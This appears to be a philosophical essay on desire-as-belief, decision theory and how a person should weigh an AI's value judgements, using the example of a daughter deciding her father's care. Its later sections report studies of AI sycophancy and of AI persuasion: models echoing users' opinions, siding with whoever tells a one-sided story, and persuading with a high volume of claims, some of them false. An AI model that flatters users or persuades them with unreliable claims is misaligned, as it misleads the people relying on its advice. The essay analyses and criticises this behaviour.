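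An AI may speak more often about plans that are under way, provided that its verdicts are equally reliable about those plans and others. Suppose it comments on 90% of the plans that are under way and on 45% of the others, and its verdicts are correct 80% of the time in both cases. Its endorsement then raises Ana's credence that her father will stay from 1/2 to 2/3, as the indiscriminate AI's does. But C(A°) and C(A° given A) both rise to 0.8, because being under way doubles the chance of an endorsement whether or not the plan is good.

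Ana also has to be sure which kind of AI she is using. If she is 90% confident that it judges only merit and 10% confident that it is the other kind, its endorsement raises C(A°) to about 0.77 and C(A° given A) to about 0.75. The thesis requires the two to be exactly equal, so even this small gap violates it.

The repair also requires changing Bradley and List's restriction. A maximally specific factual state includes everything the AI says. If the AI's statements are evidence about value, such a state contains evidence about how good it is, and Independence fails for the propositions that the restricted thesis was supposed to cover. The thesis should therefore apply to states that specify everything except testimony, including how long her father lives and how contented he is. That seems acceptable when the AI's remarks don't make his life better or worse.

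### Three claims that can't all be true

Bradley and List end with a choice among three claims, which they agree with Lewis are inconsistent:

- The desire for A always equals the belief that A is desirable.
- Learning that A is true never changes the desire for A.
- A and the proposition that A is desirable are sometimes correlated, either before or after an admissible update.

Bradley and List think nobody would plausibly assert the desire-as-belief equation, Invariance, and correlations between value facts and other facts all at once. Humeans reject the equation. Supporters of desire-as-belief reject the correlations if they adopt the product construction, and reject Invariance if they accept the correlations. Campbell lists Bradley and List among those who argue that Invariance is false, but they reject it only where there are correlations. For example, if his father's moving in would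 be a sign that it was a good idea, a son should expect to feel differently about it once he learns that it will happen.

Their other argument against Invariance, about how much each event in a decathlon should count towards athletic ability, is weaker. Someone who sprints badly and jumps well will prefer worlds in which jumping counts for more. If she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might prefer the opposite, and Bradley and List conclude that her evaluations of worlds change with her beliefs. But a complete world specifies both how well she performs and how much each event counts, and she values "jumps well, and jumping counts for more" as she did before. Only her desire that jumping should count for more has changed, because it averages over her possible performances, just as Ana's desire that her father stay averaged over the weather. Lewis's argument was about the complete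 cases, so the example doesn't affect it.

The product construction removes all correlation between fact and value, so Ana cannot learn values from anyone. The repair removes only the correlation between A and A°, so she can learn from reports that meet the likelihood condition.

But even that is difficult if she intends to act on what she learns. Suppose she hasn't yet asked the AI that judges only merit, and has decided to keep her father at home if and only if it endorses the plan. He will then stay with probability 0.8 if staying is good and 0.2 if it is not. His staying is therefore already evidence that staying is good, and raises her credence from C(A°) = 0.5 to C(A° given A) = 0.8. Her plan to follow reliable advice has produced the correlation that the repair was meant to exclude. The correlation disappears once she hears the answer, because her choice then gives her no further evidence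 about value.

So an agent who expects to be guided by testimony has to accept correlations between A and A°, and must give up either Invariance or the equation. Within Jeffrey's theory, denying Invariance doesn't save the simple equation while A° is fixed. Without Invariance, Ana's desire could be 0.5 now and 0.8 if she learned that he was staying, which seems to leave room for testimony, but she would need a different measure of desire to keep the equation.

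The remaining option is to give up the equation, which Bradley and List associate with Humeans. Price gave it up too, though he was defending a link between desire and belief about the good. His conditional equation sets V(A) at 0.8 both before Ana asks and after the AI endorses her father's staying. The value is already 0.8 before she asks because news that he was staying would mean that the AI had endorsed it. The conditional equation allows for testimony without requiring facts and values to be independent or the AI's reports to take any particular form.

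## Causal decision theory and other repairs

By Price's equation, the value of her father's staying was already 0.8 before Ana had asked the AI anything, because news that he was staying would have meant that the AI had endorsed it. A causal decision theorist would object that keeping him at home without asking would do nothing to make it a good idea, so Ana should judge that choice by its effects and not by what it would be a sign of.

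### What would happen if he stayed

To evaluate A causally, Ana supposes it counterfactually. The usual example is the shooting of President Kennedy. If Oswald did not in fact shoot him, someone else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Write C* for Ana's credences on the counterfactual supposition that her father stays. The causal desirability of A is then

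U(A) = sum over w of (value of w) × C*(w).

Lewis kept this measure, U, for choice and used V for desire. On his view, Mary could be right to take both boxes and also right to hope that she had taken only one. Byrne and Hájek object to this split in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* and suggest that the anti-Humean should claim U(A) = C(A°). Graham Oddie suggested something similar. Lewis's proof doesn't apply to this claim, because it assumes that learning A leaves the value of A unchanged, which is true of V(A) but may not be true of U(A).

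Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that this is no shortcut. His key step is to find another change of mind that does keep U(A) fixed. Imagine an agent whose actual credences are C*. Supposing A again makes no difference to her, so A has the same causal desirability for her as for Ana. If she is coherent, the thesis sets that desirability at C*(A°), and for Ana it sets it at C(A°). Hence

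C*(A°) = C(A°).

This is a causal counterpart of Independence. It yields a contradiction only when combined with an account of counterfactual supposition, and Williams shows that either of two popular accounts is enough. The first uses dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how outcomes depend causally on what the agent does. C*(X) is the average of C(X given A and k) over these hypotheses k, weighted by her credence in each. If she is certain of one hypothesis, C*(X) equals C(X given A), so the condition reduces to the original Independence, which fails when she learns "A or A°". The second account equates C*(X) with the expected chance of X given A, and Williams applies the same argument to the chances.

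The argument requires an agent who knows exactly how things depend on her choice but doesn't know whether that choice is good, and there may be no such agent. (This analysis is not in Williams's paper.) Suppose A° means that A would lead to a good outcome, and each dependency hypothesis settles whether it would. An agent certain of one hypothesis then has a credence of 1 or 0 in A°, which is a trivial case. For any other agent, U(A) is her total credence in the hypotheses on which A leads to a good outcome, which equals C(A°).

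On these assumptions, the equation still holds after the update on which Lewis's version failed. When Ana learns "A or A°", her credence that staying would be good rises to 2/3, and so does U(A). If she then learns that her father is staying, both fall to 1/2. The causal theory allows this violation of Invariance.

It works because U averages out as a credence does. Ana's credence in a fixed proposition always equals the average of the credences she might have after learning something, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Any measure of desire that always equals such a credence must average out the same way, and news value doesn't, as Mary's lottery showed.

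This result fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose Ana knows that staying would have a 0.7 chance of turning out well. The true dependency hypothesis then does not settle whether A° is true, and Williams's proof applies. A defender can reply that there is still a fact about how things would turn out. On Robert Stalnaker's account of conditionals, "if A were true, things would be good" is true when things are good at the closest world where A is true. An agent who supposes A by imaging moves her credence in each world to the closest world where A is true. Her credence in the conditional then equals her credence, on that supposition, that things are good. If A° is this conditional, the equation holds for every credence function.

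Williams accepts that this version is consistent but thinks it gives terrible advice. Suppose you can play the devil's game, a very long series of coin flips. If every flip lands heads, the result is hell. Otherwise you get two sweets. If you decline to play, you get one. Lewis and Williams defend theories of counterfactuals on which a fair coin flipped a billion times wouldn't land heads every time. Imaging therefore gives hell no weight and recommends playing, even though you know the chance of hell is above zero.

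Rejecting those theories of counterfactuals would still leave some mismatch. Williams argues that no counterfactual can have a credence that always equals the expected chance, for much the same reason that Lewis gave about ordinary conditionals. The mismatch needn't be as bad as in the devil's game, though. Either way, if an AI tells Ana that her father would be safe at home, she should also ask for the chance, because the statement may count as true even though there is a tiny chance of a fatal fire.

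A causal version with only two levels of goodness also fails in the case of the two drowning friends. This particular failure is easy to fix by replacing the credence that A would lead to a good outcome with the expected goodness of the outcome A would lead to.

For testimony, the causal and evidential measures differ most when the AI's answer depends on what Ana is going to do. One illustration is the AI that always picks hypothesis 1, that contentment matters most, when the user is going to keep her father at home. Otherwise it is right 80% of the time. After it picked hypothesis 1, Ana's overall credence in that hypothesis was 0.39. It is correct to use 0.39 for both options on the causal measure, though not on Broome's thesis, because where her father lives has no effect on what matters. On the causal measure, staying is then worth 5.1 and moving 5.2.

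| | Credence in hypothesis 1 | Staying | Moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal measure, Ana undecided | 0.39 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Causal measure, Ana sure he will stay | 0.30 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Causal measure, Ana sure he will move | 0.63 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Broome's thesis, whatever she expects | 0.30 if he stays, 0.63 if he moves | 4.4 | 4.7 |

As soon as Ana settles on one option, the causal measure favours the other. She learns nothing from the AI's answer if she is about to keep him at home, but if she is about to move him, the answer is good evidence that she shouldn't. Broome's thesis gives her a stable preference for the care home. An AI that judged only the merits would not cause this problem, and the two measures would agree about it.

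### Agents who fall short of the ideal

Byrne and Hájek describe two further replies that leave V unchanged. One is that Lewis has refuted the thesis only for hyper-idealised agents, who have an exact credence in every proposition and can condition on any of them. Ana's credences are vaguer, but that doesn't help much when a single update can put C(A°) at 0.92 and leave C(A° given A) at 0.1.

A limit on what people can learn would help more. Williams prefers a reply of this sort, which applies even to ideal agents. Conditioning may be the right way to respond to evidence even if some propositions could never be anyone's total evidence. He doubts that someone can learn a plain fact such as A without changing any of her opinions about what is good, all things considered.

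But Ana doesn't have to learn "A or A°" directly, since an endorsement from an AI that approves of a plan if it is good or already under way has the same effect. To exclude the case, one would have to claim that no rational person could believe an AI worked like that, even though the belief might well be true.

Williams also mentions Andrew McGonigal's suggestion that the update leaves Ana rational but with a poorer concept of goodness. On this view, a person has the full concept only if her judgments about the good match her desires. Ana's new thought would still pick out the proposition A°, so the AI could tell her something about it. But she would no longer be required to want what she judged good, and uptake would fail.

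Non-ideal agents cause a further problem for the first escape. Ana hoped to learn a value by conditioning, so that her credence in A° would rise by a definite amount and her desire would rise with it. If she is too unlike a Bayesian agent for Lewis's proof to apply to her, it is unclear why that calculation should apply either.

### What decision theory leaves out

Byrne and Hájek's last suggestion is to deny that decision theory can express what the anti-Humean believes. This has some merit. Two people can share every credence and desirability even though one is moved by her belief that a thing is good, while the other has the same belief but merely happens to want the thing as well. If the anti-Humean is making a claim about what moves people, the desire-as-belief equation doesn't capture it.

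However, the equation may still follow from the claim. If believing something good to degree 0.8 must produce a desire of strength 0.8, and V measures the strength of desires, then V(A) must equal C(A°), whatever makes them match. The anti-Humean therefore has to say either that V measures something other than the desires she means, or that the connection has no definite strength.

Either answer would protect her view from Lewis's results but leave it of little use to Ana, who wants to know how much the AI's statement should change her preference. Williams regrets this as a loss for both sides, because decision theorists could not then study how people should choose if the anti-Humean is right. He points out that Broome's thesis is at least one consistent way to express such a view, although it links desire to beliefs about complete outcomes. One might also want to explain how the belief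 that giving *this* money to charity is good motivates someone.

### Changing the claim

Ruth Weintraub addresses the thesis itself in *Desire as belief, Lewis notwithstanding* (2007). Daskal, in *Absolute value as belief* (2010), credits her with showing that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's formulation. Oddie keeps the equation but treats it as an ideal, as Williams explains. Someone who believes in facts about value can accept that people often fail to want what they judge good, and still regard harmony between desires and judgments as the ideal.

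Treating harmony as an ideal doesn't protect the thesis from Lewis's proof, because the proof is about rational agents. Williams notes that an agent could still meet Oddie's ideal at any one time, and that the worry is how little information would destroy the harmony.

Ana could try to restore the equality between V(A) and C(A°) after each update. When she learned "A or A°", V(A) stayed at 1/2 and C(A°) rose to 2/3, so she would have to raise V(A) to keep the credences her evidence gave her. As an illustration, she could raise the value of "he stays, and staying is not good" from 0 to 1/3, since 1 and 1/3 average to 2/3. But then an endorsement that gives her no information about the merits of his staying would make her assign a higher value to the case where staying is not good. It would be better to accept the mismatch between V(A) and C(A°).

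Daskal replaces Lewis's formulation with his own, which he argues is both a plausible reading of anti-Humeanism and immune to arguments like Lewis's. He also hopes it will give critics a view to argue against that anti-Humeans actually hold.

Whether a substitute of this kind helps Ana depends on how it handles the averaging requirement. If it equates some new measure of A with a credence in a fixed proposition, then the measure's expected level after new evidence must equal its current level, as with credences. The value of a fully specified possibility easily meets this requirement because it never changes, whatever the AI says. Ana therefore still needs separate hypotheses about value to learn anything from the AI.

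### Campbell's objection to the proof

Campbell claims that Lewis's argument rests on a false assumption, that A and A° are logically independent. Lewis pictures them as two overlapping regions, so that each of the four combinations gets some credence. Campbell thinks that a defender of the thesis must reject this picture. Let H again be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. On the supposition that A is certain, his equation for the tautology, V(T) = C(H), becomes V(A) = C(H given A), so by the thesis

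C(A°) = C(H given A).

He concludes that C(A°) is already a credence conditional on A. Conditioning on A a second time changes nothing, so C(A° given A) must equal C(A°) before and after any update.

The derivation doesn't refute Lewis, who had also derived Independence from the thesis. The rest of his proof shows that no proposition can satisfy Independence after every update, except in trivial cases. Campbell would need to produce a proposition that does, and a short calculation (added here) shows that he can't. If Ana gives a credence of 1/4 to each combination of A or its negation with H or its negation, then C(H given A) is 1/2, so C(A°) should be 1/2. If she learned that her father will stay or things will be good, C(H given A) would become 1, and so would C(A°). If she learned the opposite, that he will move and things won't be good, both would become 0. She gives the first a credence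 of 3/4, so her present credence in a fixed A° has to be 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, not 1/2.

Campbell replies to objections drawn from Lewis's work on conditionals that they are controversial and are not the argument Lewis gave. That reply doesn't answer this objection, because the calculation relies only on conditioning and the assumption that A° is one fixed proposition, both of which Lewis used in his own argument.

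Campbell could still deny that A° is a proposition in the ordinary sense. "Staying is good" might work like a bet that is called off if Ana's father moves, so that it is neither true nor false in that case. Ana's credence in it would then be C(H given A). But this makes the thesis close to Price's, and Ana would have to condition on the fact that the AI made the statement, as she does on Broome's view.

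She would also have to check whose H the AI's report was based on. To keep the thesis distinct from Desire by Necessity, Campbell lets H vary between rational agents, so each agent measures outcomes by her own standard. If the AI reports how her father's staying scores by its standard, she can't infer how it scores by hers, and the requirement of shared content fails unless the two standards happen to coincide.

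### Adopting a ranking without a value proposition

Perhaps Ana could change her desires directly, without needing a proposition about value, by using a rule that works on desirabilities the way Jeffrey's rule works on credences.

Jeffrey's own *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977) offers only a partial repair. It answers a puzzle from Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker, which *The kinematics of belief and desire* recounts. Someone who decides on an act she finds desirable, and is sure she will carry it out, gives it a credence of 1. Its desirability then falls to that of a tautology, and she seems to have lost her reason for acting. Jeffrey replied that her indifference depends on her already performing the act. In this case, her desires have changed only because her credences have.

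Richard Bradley's model also allows new desirabilities as inputs. Suppose an experience changes how much Ana values some exclusive and exhaustive propositions B₁, B₂ and so on, but leaves all her credences alone. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the resulting formula for any other proposition X:

V_new(X) = V(X) + sum over i of (V_new(Bᵢ) − V(Bᵢ)) × C(Bᵢ given X).

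Suppose Ana values her father's staying at 5 and his moving at 5.5, and thinks he has a 0.8 chance of being contented if he stays and a 0.3 chance if he moves. The AI values his contentment 2 points more than she does, and she adopts its valuation. The value of staying rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to 6.6, and the value of moving rises by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to 6.1, so she now wants him to stay. (These figures leave out the uniform shift that resets the zero.) Her basic values have changed but her credences haven't, and the example doesn't involve A°, so Lewis's results don't apply.

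The formula shows what follows from valuing contentment more highly, but it doesn't justify doing so. As Grüne-Yanoff reports, Bradley's rule can represent *any* change from one coherent state of mind to another, given a suitable choice of the propositions Bᵢ. Ana would still comply with it if a hypnotist had caused the change. Bradley doesn't claim otherwise. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* he describes conditioning methods as tools in the "art of judgment", not as valid rules of inference.

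A defender could point out that Jeffrey's rule doesn't justify new credences either. When Ana half-saw the forecast with the sound off, the rule took her new credence of 0.8 as given. But the weather service had either forecast a hard winter or not, so the 0.8 could be too high or too low, and she could check by turning up the sound. If there is no proposition about value for her new valuation to match, it is hard to say what would make a change of 2 points too large.

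Grüne-Yanoff makes a similar complaint, using the example of a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three complete rankings fit the new preference, and Bradley's model doesn't select one. Grüne-Yanoff proposes a principle of conservatism, on which agents keep every preference they have no better reason to drop, because changing preferences takes effort, old preferences store the results of past reasoning, and people's plans and identities depend on keeping their preferences fairly stable. The principle excludes the ranking that reverses all three of the diner's original comparisons, but it doesn't decide between the other two, which each reverse two comparisons.

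The same gap could matter a great deal to Ana. Suppose she ranks the care home first, her own spare room second and her father's house third, and the AI persuades her that his house is better than the care home. She could move the care home to the bottom, which would put her spare room first, or move his house to the top. Conservatism permits both changes, so it doesn't determine where her father should live.

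In the example with two hypotheses about value, her prior credences and the AI's reliability settled how far she should move. Without them she needs some other rule, such as going halfway. Say that she thinks staying is worse than moving by 1, one AI holds that staying is better by 6, and another holds that moving is better by 4. (The rule and the figures are an illustration, and they assume a common scale.)

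| | Advantage of staying after the first answer | After the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI that favours staying answers first | 2.5 | −0.75 |
| The AI that favours moving answers first | −2.5 | 1.75 |

She ends up agreeing with whichever AI answers last. If she had instead conditioned on both answers, and thought the AIs were independent and each 80% reliable, the answers would have cancelled out in either order and left her at −1.

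Going halfway also treats repeated answers as new evidence. If Ana asks the first AI the same question three times, the advantage of staying goes to 2.5, then 4.25, then about 5.1, even if she knew after the first answer exactly what the others would be. Under conditioning, the repeats would have no effect, because she was already certain of them. The halfway rule also doesn't protect her from absurd advice. If an AI thought her father's contentment worthless, she would move halfway to that view at once, whereas a very low prior credence in it would have kept her close to where she began.

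Ana could instead give each AI a weight based on its record. But without propositions about value, the record can contain only ordinary facts, such as how often families who followed the advice were later glad they did. She would then have to decide for herself how much that matters.

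## When an AI's statement about value is evidence

Broome's thesis lets Ana's desires follow her beliefs about value, as in the example with two hypotheses, but it leaves open how much an AI's statement should change those beliefs. That depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability that the AI would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make it if it were false. Let R be the AI's report that it would be good for her father to stay. Conditioning multiplies the odds on A° by the ratio:

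C_new(A°) / C_new(not A°) = [C(A°) / C(not A°)] × [C(R given A°) / C(R given not A°)].

The AI that judged a plan only on its merits was right 80% of the time, whether or not the plan was good, so its endorsement has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. That turned even odds into 4 to 1, which is why Ana's credence rose from 0.5 to 0.8. If she had started at 0.1, the same endorsement would have taken her only to 0.31. (The worked examples here are illustrations, with invented numbers unless a named study supplies them.)

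A single accuracy figure can mislead Ana. If 80% of the plans that people describe to an AI are good, an AI that approves of every plan is right 80% of the time, but its approval has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. Ana needs to know how often the AI approves of good plans and how often it approves of bad ones. On Price's or Broome's view, she should estimate both rates on the supposition that her father stays.

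### An AI that echoes its user

Ana tells the AI that her father has lived in his house for forty years and that she would hate to see him leave. Her credence is still 0.5, but she sounds as if she favours his staying. Suppose the AI echoes the user's apparent opinion three times in four, and otherwise gives its own verdict, which is right 80% of the time. If staying is good, it endorses staying with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. If staying isn't good, the probability is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80.

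| | Probability if staying is good | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Ana's credence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent AI endorses staying | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Independent AI opposes staying | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| Echoing AI endorses staying | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| Echoing AI opposes staying | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.20 |

The echoing AI's agreement barely changes her view, but its disagreement is as strong evidence as the independent AI's, because it disagrees with her only when it isn't echoing. It will disagree in only one conversation in eight.

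If Ana can't tell which kind of AI she is using and thinks the two equally likely, an endorsement raises her credence in the value claim to about 0.64. It also raises her credence that the AI is an echo from 0.5 to about 0.64, so she should trust its next endorsement less.

She can learn more by asking twice, once as herself and once posing as her brother, who wants their father to move. Suppose the AI has one underlying verdict and decides separately each time whether to echo the asker. With probability 3/4, the two answers differ, each matching what the asker wants, and she learns nothing. Otherwise the answers agree, and she can give the shared answer the full ratio of 4 or 1/4.

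### How often models side with the user

Researchers have run a version of this test on real systems, using posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the poster and paired each post with a version told by the other party. They asked four models for a one-word verdict on each version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of the pairs when the researchers used the developer interface, and in 43% when they used the consumer app.

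These figures put an upper limit on the likelihood ratio, though Klem and Peters don't calculate it. If the forum's verdicts are correct, the model cleared at least 82.3% of the people who were at fault when used through the developer interface, and at most 100% of those who weren't. The ratio for "you did nothing wrong" is therefore at most 1/0.823, or about 1.2, which would raise someone's credence that they did nothing wrong from 0.5 to at most 0.55. In the app, the ratio is at most 2.3, which would raise the same credence to at most 0.70.

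The direction of that difference was unusual. On a wider set of measures, including validating the user's feelings and softening criticism, Klem and Peters generally found more flattery in the apps than in the developer interfaces. Most published tests use the developer interfaces, so they may make the systems Ana uses look more independent than they are.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 older models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed what the person had done in 51% of cases. By the same reasoning, approval from a typical model in this group had a ratio of at most about 2. The rate varied widely between models. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, ran a similar comparison on eight models and found rates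 from 18% to 65%.

The posters were describing quarrels, and Ana is asking about her father's care, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but one of the mechanisms might. A taxonomy of sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes cases in which a model builds on a one-sided story about someone who isn't present. Ana's father isn't in the conversation either, and everything the AI knows about him comes from her.

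An AI can agree with a user without flattering them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers have no clear line between sycophancy and personalisation. An AI that has learned how much Ana values her father's independence may be right to take it into account, particularly if "good" means what she would want on reflection. But Ana already knows her own opinion, so an answer that depends only on that opinion gives her no new evidence on either reading of "good".

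Cheng and colleagues, who measured the 51%, also studied how flattery affects people. In one of their three experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a version that didn't flatter. Across the experiments, participants also trusted the flattering AI more, whereas a Bayesian who knew how the system worked would have discounted its praise. The researchers found no sign that telling people a reply came from an AI, or making its style less friendly, reduced these effects.

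### Three windows, one model

Ana might look for a second opinion by asking the same model again in two new windows. It endorses staying in all three conversations. If the three answers came from independent advisers, each with a ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 64 and her credence would be 0.98.

But the three copies share their training, so they share most of their mistakes. Suppose the model has a settled leaning on her question, which is right 80% of the time, and each conversation reports that leaning with probability 0.95. One endorsement raises her credence to 0.77. Three raise it to just under 0.80, and even a thousand couldn't raise it above 0.80, because they are evidence only of which way the model leans. If she treated the three as independent advisers, each as reliable as a single conversation, her credence would rise to 0.97.

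The 0.95 is realistic for some models. In the example, two conversations give different answers about 9.5% of the time. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of moral dilemmas from four models and found that a model's judgment changed in 4% to 13% of repeated runs.

Ana can face the same problem with other people's opinions. If her brother and her father's doctor both favour staying because they asked the same AI, the three sources give her only one independent opinion. Models from different companies probably share some errors too, since they learn from much of the same human writing. It is hard to say how many, because there is no agreed list of correct answers about value to check them against.

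### Persuasion

Ana may find the AI's answer convincing, as people often do. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) studied how people rate such advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that earlier participants had rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a moral expert's. It also presents three experiments on why people follow AI moral advice.

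All three experiments used everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 participants read advice written by GPT-4o that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. The direction of the advice shifted their judgments by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. A label attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. The attribution made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

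In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers. For example, it told one participant with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated this version far lower than the one with a good record, but Landes and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two versions' later advice about a dilemma influenced them. The estimate is imprecise enough to allow a modest effect. Even so, a record this bad should have brought the likelihood ratio close to 1.

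The third experiment varied the reasons the AI gave for its selfish recommendation. Some of the 663 participants read sensible reasons. Others read only a restatement of the dilemma after the recommendation, which was just as persuasive. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient, and moved about 7 points in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough". Deferring in this way would protect Ana from absurd advice, but not from mistaken advice that sounds plausible.

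An AI that is trying to persuade can outdo skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, elite competitive debaters and AI systems argued for assigned positions on British policy. The debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

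Much of the AI's persuasive power seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when more of the claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up.

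An AI can therefore be persuasive without being reliable. The researchers told each AI which position to defend, so a strong case was no evidence that the position was correct. To estimate the likelihood ratio, Ana has to ask how probable such a convincing argument for staying would be if staying were a bad idea. She can get a rough answer by asking the AI for its best case for the care home. If that case is equally convincing, the quality of the argument has a ratio near 1, and she should consider only whether the argument's claims are true and how much they matter.

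### Checking an adviser without an answer key

Ana can check a weather service's forecasts against the weather, but if she asks an AI whether contentment matters more than length of life, nothing that happens later will settle the answer. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange suggests that some AI systems qualify as authorities because of their demonstrated reliability. Reliability is hard to demonstrate on questions of value, but there are at least three partial tests.

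One test of an AI's reliability about value is whether it agrees with us on clear cases. Approving of robbing an old man to pay for a holiday would disqualify an AI at once, and low scores on cases like this are a good reason to ignore an adviser. High scores are harder to interpret. Suppose Ana thinks the AI is equally likely to be one of two kinds. One kind is right about hard questions 80% of the time. The other has learned what most people say about easy questions and does no better than chance on hard ones. If the AI endorses a claim about a hard question, her credence that the claim is true should rise from 0.5 to 0.65. If both kinds would pass every clear case, her credence should still be 0.65 after the AI gets a hundred of them right, because the score doesn't help her tell which kind it is.

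There is some reason to worry about hard cases. Van Nuenen found that models' verdicts were least stable on morally ambiguous dilemmas, and Ana's question is ambiguous. A case that seems clear may also be less clear than it looks. In a society that took slavery for granted, an AI would have lost marks for condemning it.

A second test is coherence. When van Nuenen made superficial changes to the wording of a dilemma, the verdict changed in 7.5% of cases, no more than expected from the models' ordinary inconsistency. When he kept the content but changed the narrative point of view, the verdict changed in 24.3%. If a conflict has a single right answer and an AI gives different verdicts on two versions of it, at least one verdict is wrong. So the average error rate over the two versions is at least half of 24.3%, or about 12%.

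An AI's statements about value must be coherent to count as evidence, but coherence is not enough. An AI that always put the convenience of adult children first would be perfectly coherent. Training for coherence can also leave a model biased toward whoever describes the conflict, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) illustrates. Researchers trained a language model on moral arguments that the model scored itself. After training, its judgments stayed the same when the researchers reordered the material, but it still sided with the narrator of both versions of a conflict in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often than before.

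Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples made it about as consistent and cut the rate of siding with both narrators to 26.8%. But it also accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts and called 32 of 587 fairly clear cases irresolvable, up from 5. So a model can improve on one test of coherence and get worse on another. Similarly, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) notes that a model can pass paraphrase tests and still change its moral position when someone words a proposal negatively.

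Researchers can test for flattery directly where they know the right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model gives the correct answer when nobody has suggested another. For a question about value, researchers can still compare the AI's answer to a neutral question with its answer to a leading one. A difference shows that the AI is repeating the user's suggestion, but matching answers show only that the opinion is the AI's own, not that it is correct.

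The third test is the AI's record on factual premises. Suppose it tells Ana that staying is better because her father would see his neighbours most days and would find it hard to make friends in a care home. Both claims are predictions, and she can compare the AI's earlier predictions of this kind with what happened. An AI that is usually wrong about them gives bad advice whatever its values are. But she can't tell from a good record whether the AI gives these considerations the right weight.

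The three tests are better at identifying bad advisers than good ones. Together, they could justify Ana treating an AI's verdict as weak or moderate evidence, but it is hard to see how they could justify a ratio as high as 100 on a question that divides thoughtful people. If she assigns such a ratio, she will have to base it on her prior opinion about how these systems work.

### The dispute over moral deference

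Suppose the tests went well and Ana has good reason to think that the AI judges such questions better than she does. Some philosophers think she still shouldn't simply take its word. They have in mind what Sarah McGrath calls *pure* moral deference, in which someone knows all the relevant non-moral facts and accepts a moral conclusion only because another person has asserted it. McGrath finds this troubling in a way that deferring to a doctor or a map isn't, and she thinks this difference is puzzling for anyone who believes in moral facts. If moral facts exist, some people presumably know more of them than others, and it should be normal to ask those people.

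Alison Hills explains the contrast by arguing that testimony can give someone knowledge without understanding. On her view, Ana might come to know from the AI that her father should stay, but the AI's testimony alone wouldn't let her understand why. She therefore couldn't explain the decision to him, or see what would follow if his eyesight got worse. Hills thinks that acting well involves acting for the reasons that make an action right, and someone who merely defers doesn't grasp those reasons.

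David Enoch defends moral deference by pointing to the people a mistake would harm. He imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later, and who has a friend with better judgment. Enoch argues that when the next war approaches, the man should follow his friend, because that makes him less likely to support something terrible. Insisting on working it out for himself would put his own moral development ahead of other people's lives. Enoch can accept that it would be better not to need the friend.

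Ana's father bears most of the risk of her decision, so Enoch's argument is strong in her case. If she decides alone at a credence of 0.5, she has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly. Following the independent AI lowers that chance to 20%, but following the echoing AI lowers it only to 42.5%, so Enoch's argument depends on her being able to tell the two apart. Hills's objection doesn't depend on this, because even an infallible oracle wouldn't give her understanding.

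The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Conditioning determines how confident Ana should be and, given a thesis like Broome's, what she should prefer, but not whether she understands her choice or deserves credit for it. She could defer to the AI today because the decision is urgent, and keep asking questions afterwards until she understood. That wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a choice made without understanding is defective, but most people would hope a daughter who had to decide by Friday would do this.

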